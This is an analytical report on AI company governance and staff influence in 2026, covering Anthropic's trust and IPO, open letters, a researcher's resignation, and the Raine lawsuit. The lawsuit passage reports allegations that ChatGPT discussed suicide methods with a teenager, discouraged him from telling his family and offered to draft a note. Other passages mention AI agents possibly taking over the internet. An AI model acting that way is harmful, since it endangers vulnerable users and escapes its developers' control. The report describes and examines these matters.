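Employees may still have made it harder for Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he expected resignations, he would have counted them as a reason to refuse, and nobody outside the company would have known. But he and his staff appear to have wanted the same thing, so the case cannot show what happens when they disagree.

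OpenAI is a useful comparison because it was also negotiating with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to support Anthropic's two limits and refuse the same demands. TechCrunch reported that more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed by the day of the deadline. The signatories said the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. Safety staff usually lose to the argument that a rival will do the work anyway, and these employees tried to counter it by promising to oppose their own managers.

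OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Sam Altman said it contained the same two limits, but critics thought the wording allowed too much. Within days OpenAI added stronger language on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. The employees failed to stop the deal, but they and angry customers may have improved it.

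More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later filed a statement in court supporting Anthropic. Publicly helping a competitor took some courage, but it was easier than refusing to work on their own companies' contracts, which would have tested their leverage over their employers more directly.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Leaders who agree with their staff today may disagree in ten years, or be replaced by people who do. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its mission against such changes. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and weigh the public's interests alongside those of investors.

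The Trust holds a special class of stock, used mainly to elect directors. At first it could elect one of five, rising to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It now elects four of seven. It also receives advance notice of some important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

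The Trust cannot block a model's release itself. It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them, and that could take longer than launching the model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing explicit requiring managers to leave release decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point, at least on paper, because its safety committee can stop a release directly.

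Frazier called the Trust a gamble on the character of five people. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, four of the five seats were filled: by Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and have no obvious reason to favour investors. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A trustee without technical knowledge would depend on somebody inside the company to explain why a model was dangerous, much as OpenAI's safety committee does.

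### How shareholders could end the Trust

Anthropic allows a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Fried and Reiter welcomed the clause, but critics feared it would let investors remove the Trust as soon as it cost them money.

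Outsiders could not judge how likely that was because the trust agreement was not public. In early October 2026, loops found no clause in the company's charter that let shareholders overrule the Trust, and presumed it was in the unpublished agreement.

The listing made a revolt by investors much less likely. Anthropic's seven founders now share a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. They would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their other shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If ending the Trust took, say, 75% of those votes, investors could not end it alone, because all their shares together carry 49.9%. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the investors' votes.

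The threat to the Trust therefore now comes from the founders rather than stock-market investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees agree. That is reassuring to anyone who trusts the founders more than the trustees, but it also means the Trust has the least power over the people it would most need to restrain if they changed their minds.

### A vote for employees

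Employees have gained an unusual formal say in who sits on the board. The Trust can fill three of its four board seats freely, but a committee of the board can reject its choice for the fourth and put it to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Staff vote through a special class of stock that pays them nothing and that the founders cannot hold.

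This seat could decide who controls the board, and no tobacco scientist or Exxon researcher ever had a comparable vote. The founders' share elects three directors and the Trust freely elects three, so the remaining director would break a deadlock between them.

However, the employees cannot call the vote themselves. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee must first reject the Trust's choice, and that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Staff would vote on who sits on the board, not on which model to release, and only in a dispute that the leadership had chosen to bring to them. The arrangement resembles an orderly version of OpenAI's crisis in 2023. It could give staff a great deal of power to oppose the Trust but very little to oppose the founders.

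### Mission and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. The wording of that purpose has been fairly stable. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" and that every later version he saw referred instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

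The duty to balance matters most when a buyer offers a lot of money. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his price was so high that their duty to shareholders left them little choice. Directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer. A similar duty might have given Juul's directors a reason to turn down Altria's $12.8 billion, but it would not have required them to.

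Anthropic is allowed to put its mission first but is not required to. Experts told Ortutay that it has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance mission and profit, and courts give directors a lot of room. The listing reduced the stake needed to sue. In a private company, those suing must own 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's size would cost around $30 billion, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. A few well-paid employees could now bring such a case together, though they would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously.

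The founders went further in a letter to investors. Vonk reports that they kept the option of moving more slowly for safety even if it put them at a competitive disadvantage, and cited a model they had first held back from wide release because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But Mowshowitz thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

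Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a safety mission. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. Buyers may have admired the mission or doubted that it would cost them much.

### Bills and share prices

Investors who cannot vote can still sell their shares, which matters because Anthropic will need more money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counts about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within twelve months, nearly all of them for computing. That is more than twice what the company earned in nine months. Anthropic can pay these commitments because the listing and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs. But it has promised roughly $900 billion over a longer period and can pay that only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so a long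 pause would be hard to afford even if the founders or the Trust wanted one.

Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which are among the suppliers, also bought non-voting stock in the private sale. Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but that this does not show they have used those rights to press the company. The arrangement differs from Juul's sale to Altria because no supplier gained a board seat. However, Exxon's scientists lost their budget because oil prices fell, without any shareholder vote.

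The listing gave employees' large shareholdings a daily market price. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the press estimated its value at about $1.5 trillion based on the offer price, though new shares account for part of the rise. Employees can now sell shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, except in the months after a listing, when insiders usually cannot trade.

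This could loosen the golden handcuffs that 80,000 Hours warned about, and OpenAI's old threat to take back shares would not work on staff who had already sold theirs. But until they sell, staff can see how much money caution might cost them. If someone with $5 million in shares expects a delay to lower the price by 4%, arguing for that delay means risking $200,000 of their own money.

The founders have weakened that incentive for themselves by pledging to give away 80% of their stakes. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep around $4 billion. But the pledge also makes it easier for them to justify seeking a higher share price, as it does for employees who plan to give their shares away.

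### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, would begin in January instead of November. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his essay.

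He added that no incident prompted the decision, and Ortutay (2026) reports the same in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's pause earlier in the year, by contrast, followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

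If the account is right, Anthropic took a step alone that Mowshowitz had concluded a month earlier it would not take alone. The public wording of version 3.0 did not clearly require this step. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it very substantial in such a close race. A company that wanted only to deflect criticism would have chosen a step that gave up less of its lead.

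However, almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chips, data and staff would have been ready in November. If not, the delay would have happened anyway and was not a sacrifice. It did not affect models already on sale, so the company lost no revenue immediately. Amodei also announced the delay in an essay urging governments to regulate the whole industry, and an example of restraint helped his argument.

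No one has said publicly who asked for the delay, either. Employees at several companies had called for slower development in July, and some of Anthropic's own researchers may have made the case that changed Amodei's mind. He may equally have decided with the other founders and told the staff afterwards. The reassignment of 100 people will be easier to check than the motive. If most of them are still working on safety after the January run starts, Anthropic will have given up staff time it could have used to compete.

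## Public warnings by AI company staff in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI company staff were publicly warning that their own work might end in disaster, and their chief executives sometimes signed the warnings too. The tobacco researcher Victor DeNoble, by contrast, had needed his employer's permission to publish an experiment on rats. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company staff published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned as a warning.

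### What the July letter asked for

The signatories' one request was that the US government back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means that AI models do the research that produces their successors. The signatories thought the leading companies might be close to this, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

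The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They did not name an event that should trigger a slowdown, describe any of the tools or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

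People with quite different views could sign this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was against stopping. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people wanted the option of slowing down, some of whom may never want to use it.

The staff asked nothing of their own employers, so the letter was easy for employers to endorse. It could not show that staff had leverage over a company, because no company had to decide anything differently. One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly contrasted it with the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, which worked because it pressured the people in charge of OpenAI. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought letters like this were very useful because officials who know little about AI can point to them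 when they want to act.

### Who signed it

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

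That evening Andrew Trask compared the signatures from three companies with the number of people who worked there.

| Company | Signatures | Employees, from LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, which depends on what people write in their profiles. The Google staff number is far too small for the whole company, so it presumably covers only DeepMind, but some signatories may work elsewhere in Google. The staff totals also include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople. If only a third of Anthropic's staff did technical work, and all its signatures came from them, 29% of the technical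 staff would have signed.

Even exact figures could not separate conviction from permission. The share of staff who sign a letter is roughly the share who agree with it, multiplied by the chance that someone who agrees feels free to sign. Suppose that 10% sign at one company and 2% at another. Perhaps 20% agree at both, but half of those feel free to sign at the first and only a tenth at the second:

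0.20 × 0.5 = 10%, and 0.20 × 0.1 = 2%

Or perhaps half feel free to sign at both companies, but only 4% of staff at the second agree:

0.20 × 0.5 = 10%, and 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%

Anthropic's staff had little to fear from signing a letter that their chief executive had signed and their employer had praised. Some may have felt they ought to sign. Google had not endorsed the letter by the next day, so the lower share of its staff who signed might reflect caution, less worry or both. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people, and many junior employees may never have been asked to sign.

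OpenAI's signature counts allow a crude comparison. In February, staff at OpenAI and Google asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and more than 60 people at OpenAI had signed by the deadline. About 350 signed in July. The company's approval may explain part of the increase, but so may the different subject and OpenAI's disclosure, only a week earlier, of the intrusion at Hugging Face. An anonymous survey would be much better evidence of what the staff believe.

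### Soft wording and famous names

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause and found most of it too soft. It begins with the promise that AI could help create a much better future, although "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares answered that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

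Soares also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' systems, while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He thought the promise of better security and oversight made the problem sound manageable, but he expected neither to hold back a superintelligence that could improve itself. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", and he argued that the word "may" already left room for anyone who was unsure. He thanked the organisers and was glad that the signatories had been plain about automated research, but he said the result fell far short of real candour.

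Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's sentence. But he thought that the word "stop" would have put off many signatories, and that the letter was deliberately ambiguous so that people who disagreed about the danger could ask for the same preparations. He is probably right about the signatures, though nobody tried the blunter version. The ambiguity meant that legislators could learn from the letter that the chief scientists of rival companies were worried, but not how worried they were. In September, some of Coxon's colleagues were much more explicit about how worried they were.

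### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, studied mathematics at Cambridge and then worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

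His criticism of Anthropic was milder than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call either company's safety work fake. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by Common Dreams, that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

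Jeffrey Wigand had accused specific people of specific acts, such as keeping coumarin in a pipe tobacco, but Coxon had no secret study or broken rule to reveal. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single discovery. This makes his warning hard to check and made it hard for Anthropic to refute. The company had issued no response when The Next Web wrote about it.

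Coxon had worked on making models more capable, whereas most researchers who had left with well-known warnings had worked on safety. His career suggests that a safety mission can strengthen a company's capabilities work as well as its safety work. Anthropic's reputation for caution attracted a skilled researcher from a competitor, and the company then employed him to help train more powerful models.

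He gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because they vest after six. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He has not said what the shares would have been worth, and he still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned part of OpenAI. But accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise the value of that stake.

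### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade as more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

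In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport says these replies shocked him more than the resignation did. The replies are also the clearest difference from the tobacco industry. When an executive asked DeNoble whether his rats showed that nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told him not to answer. Hubinger volunteered a far more damaging opinion in public. Almost a month later, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) still described Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher.

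Hubinger's openness does not make his estimate correct. The Next Web stresses that a personal probability for something unprecedented is not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the figure near zero. But his estimate was not far from opinion in the wider field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it.

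Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes Coxon was sincere but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He worries much more about disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He also thinks people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. 80,000 Hours had warned that colleagues could talk a new recruit out of their fears, but Lambert's point suggests that colleagues who share a fear could also strengthen it.

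Anthropic's managers may also have learned from the replies how unlikely these researchers were to leave. Someone who publicly puts the chance of extinction above 10%, says the company has no plan to prevent it and keeps working there will probably not resign over one rushed test, which weakens any threat to leave. Hubinger might still go if he stopped believing that Anthropic was trying its best, so there may be a limit to what he will accept that outsiders can't see.

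Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed with him about the danger. They stayed because they took the race as given and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. He wanted them to demand different conditions instead.

### Why this resignation spread

Earlier warnings had drawn far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post explaining why he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in the first two days for Mrinank Sharma's post explaining why he left Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million for Coxon's post within two days. Views are a poor measure of how many people read or believed a post, but the gap is too large to be a counting error.

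The argument was not new. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman point out in *‘Gambling with our lives’: Another AI employee quits over safety concerns* that Anthropic also began with worried employees leaving OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Coxon was much less famous than Hinton and less senior than Leike.

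Lichtenberg thinks the public mood had changed. Opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Many readers were therefore already angry with the industry when Coxon's post appeared. Lambert also points to OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs and the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had made people outside the industry pay attention to what AI could do.

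Coxon planned some of the publicity. He had arranged an exclusive interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Lambert suspects that he also asked safety campaigners to share his post. Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers the planning normal media work and doubts that Coxon or anyone else expected the result.

Chance probably explains much of the remaining difference in views. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. A small accident, such as who shares a post in the first hour, can start one. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily, so more views do not make Coxon more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

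This element of luck makes a public resignation a poor plan for any one employee, but it might give staff as a group a little more leverage. Suppose, in the units of the earlier invented example, that four resignations in five cost a company 10 and the fifth catches on and costs it 100. The average cost is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

If the researchers have a 0.2 chance of leaving over a disputed decision, their leverage is 5.6, compared with 4 when losing them was certain to cost 20. A manager who can't tell which resignation will attract wide attention has some reason to fear all of them. However, only ten weeks after Coxon left, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed, so even this famous resignation may have cost it very little.

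### How lawmakers first reacted

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would propose a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress wanted urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session. Other members proposed a select committee or a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems.

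Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker gave no sign of planning a broad AI law. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

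Even so, Coxon made his employer's private worries a political problem, which Exxon's scientists never managed while they worked there. He did it by leaving, as DeNoble and Wigand had, but he did not have to wait years for investigators to find him.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress across the industry. According to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google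 DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. All four companies had agreed within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei went further than the July letter because he wanted companies to slow down, not merely prepare to. But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, identifies only one important step that Anthropic promised to take alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The rest of Amodei's plan depended on competitors or governments, including authoritarian ones. Altman promised evaluators similar access, but OpenAI's November programme did not fully provide it.

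Coxon may not have prompted Amodei's essay, despite the dates. Berkowitz wrote that it was not necessarily a direct response, and other evidence suggests that the executives were already moving toward its position. Amodei had signed the July letter. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. The uproar may have made Amodei publish sooner, or made it harder for his rivals to disagree.

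Coxon told TIME that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful internal models to build even better ones. The executives' statements that Saturday did not amount to such an agreement.

Critics saw other motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that both companies were spending so fast that finances rather than safety could be the real reason for a slowdown. A company running short of money would welcome a slowdown that also bound its rivals, but so would a company frightened of its own models, so calling for one is, on its own, weak evidence of either motive.

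### Whether warnings divert attention from present harm

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, thinks AI executives have found a better defence than the tobacco companies had. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about machines that might one day wipe out civilisation, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and online misinformation seem minor. This talk also suggests that only the people who built such powerful systems can control them. He observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

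His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed kept to it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a broad law addressing documented harms. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about existential risk and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Official American and European lists of AI's risks from 2016 and 2021 had not mentioned the collapse of society.

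The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's argument but does not show what caused the change. Von der Leyen might have wanted a weaker law anyway because she feared that European companies would fall behind. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives simply noticed how well the message worked. His account explains Musk better than it explains Coxon, who gave up shares, or Hubinger, who admitted that Anthropic had no plan and so undermined any claim that it could control its creation.

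But sincere warnings can divert attention too. Legislators have limited time, and spending it on superintelligence leaves less for deepfakes. There was no obvious sign of this in September 2026. Anger about data centres, a harm that people could see from their homes, seems to have helped Coxon's warning spread, and House leaders planned a vote on a data centre bill for the following week. Wimbish and Dayen argued that Congress could use existing laws without waiting for agreement about extinction.

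### Senator Moreno's charge of alarmism

In a letter on 5 October, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Stan reports that Moreno cited Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's own remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon about far more than he disagreed. Moreno wanted Amodei to stress the benefits for national security and ordinary life. According to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, he added that dealing with the risks did not have to mean pausing development or giving up America's lead.

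Disclosure rules make the contradiction that Moreno noticed less strange. Companies must describe serious risks to investors before they sell shares to the public, and Nolan had pointed out in September that for Anthropic and OpenAI these might include existential risks. An executive who believed in the danger but kept quiet about it until the shares had sold would have acted much more like a tobacco executive.

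Moreno's question is still worth asking about the buyers. Investors heard the warnings and paid more than Anthropic had first proposed. They may have disbelieved the warnings, expected to profit before any harm occurred, or taken the danger as proof of a powerful product. Sceptics mentioned in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) suspect that companies issue such warnings partly to make their products seem all-powerful. The warnings are not known to have cost Anthropic any money, so they can't count as a sacrifice, even if they were sincere.

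### How candid the companies are

The evidence that staff believe what they say is fairly strong. Axios' reporters talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. Staff at rival firms, who had little reason to help one another's marketing, described similar fears. Coxon gave up his shares, and his colleagues made Anthropic look unprepared shortly before it listed on the stock market.

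Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private. If he is right, the companies have been open about the existence of the danger but less open about how likely they think it is. This would be a smaller version of the gap between what tobacco companies knew and what they told the public. He told TIME that a culture of leaks at OpenAI discouraged frank discussion and made it hard even for employees to tell what executives thought. All this is one former employee's account, though Marks's remark about senior staff supports it.

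### What candour is worth if the work continues

OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki warned about scaling at full speed. He may have been sincere, but nobody outside OpenAI could have inferred his fears from the company's timetable.

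Many people in the industry would answer that a company cannot stop alone. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each expects to do better by continuing, whatever the others do. If this is accurate, candour will change a company's choice only if it persuades someone outside the race, usually a government, to change the consequences of continuing.

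A warning about AI also helps the people at risk less than a warning about cigarettes does. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can try to quit, but an AI catastrophe could harm people who have never used an AI model, and a warning doesn't give them a way to avoid it.

Executives' candour gives staff better words to quote. Before September, an Anthropic engineer who wanted a delay had to argue that slowing down was compatible with the mission. Afterwards, they could quote the statement by Amodei, the chief executive, that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei would have been embarrassed if his company had never slowed down, and this may have contributed to Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run.

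Outsiders can make more use of a company's written promises than of admissions of fear. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders quoted the companies' own policies. Meta had said it would stop developing any AI that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Sanders said that the moment had come. But the companies decide for themselves when a model has reached the critical level. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face intrusion might have met OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

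## Lawsuits over ChatGPT and the first AI safety laws

Courts and legislatures can make some of these decisions for the companies. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his death, and a month later California enacted the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI models. By December 2026 the harm from AI was no longer entirely in the future, nor was AI entirely unregulated.

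### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and came to confide in it. In October 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, expanded their claims in a *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. They accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product, failing to warn about it and causing his death through negligence. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

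Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's safety staff. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, later in 2024, but that after learning Google would present a new model on 14 May, Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May. To meet that date, the company allegedly squeezed months of safety tests into one week. The complaint says Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It quotes an unnamed employee as saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

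The Raines also cite resignations as evidence. Ilya Sutskever left the day after the launch and Jan Leike a few days later, and the family alleges in the complaint that the rushed launch set off both departures. The Tech Justice Law Project says the family expects to submit evidence that Sutskever quit over the release. The timing fits that claim, but both men had older reasons to leave. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, and said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike complained about computing power and the company's priorities in general. The complaint also contains some historical errors. For example, the Raines claim in it that every director who dismissed Altman was forced out, but Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

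A more serious difficulty is that the quoted safety staff were often working on a different danger. OpenAI's preparedness team, which admitted that its GPT-4o tests were "squeezed", evaluated catastrophic risks. Even if the team was short of time, a longer test might not have examined how the model talks to a depressed teenager over several months.

OpenAI's own results are better evidence about the tests. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time on single-question tests. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from tests that included longer conversations, and GPT-4o scored 73.5%. OpenAI had also chosen harder examples for the new tests, so length may not explain the whole drop. But the company acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations like Adam's.

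The Raines say OpenAI also loosened its rules to keep users engaged. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI issued new guidelines instructing the model to give distressed users room to talk, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

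Anyone can check the wording and dates of the rules, but the motive for changing them is harder to establish. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not every mention of suicide. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk to someone in distress might also harm them. Emails between the people who rewrote the rules could show whether they were considering engagement, users' welfare or both.

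### OpenAI's defence

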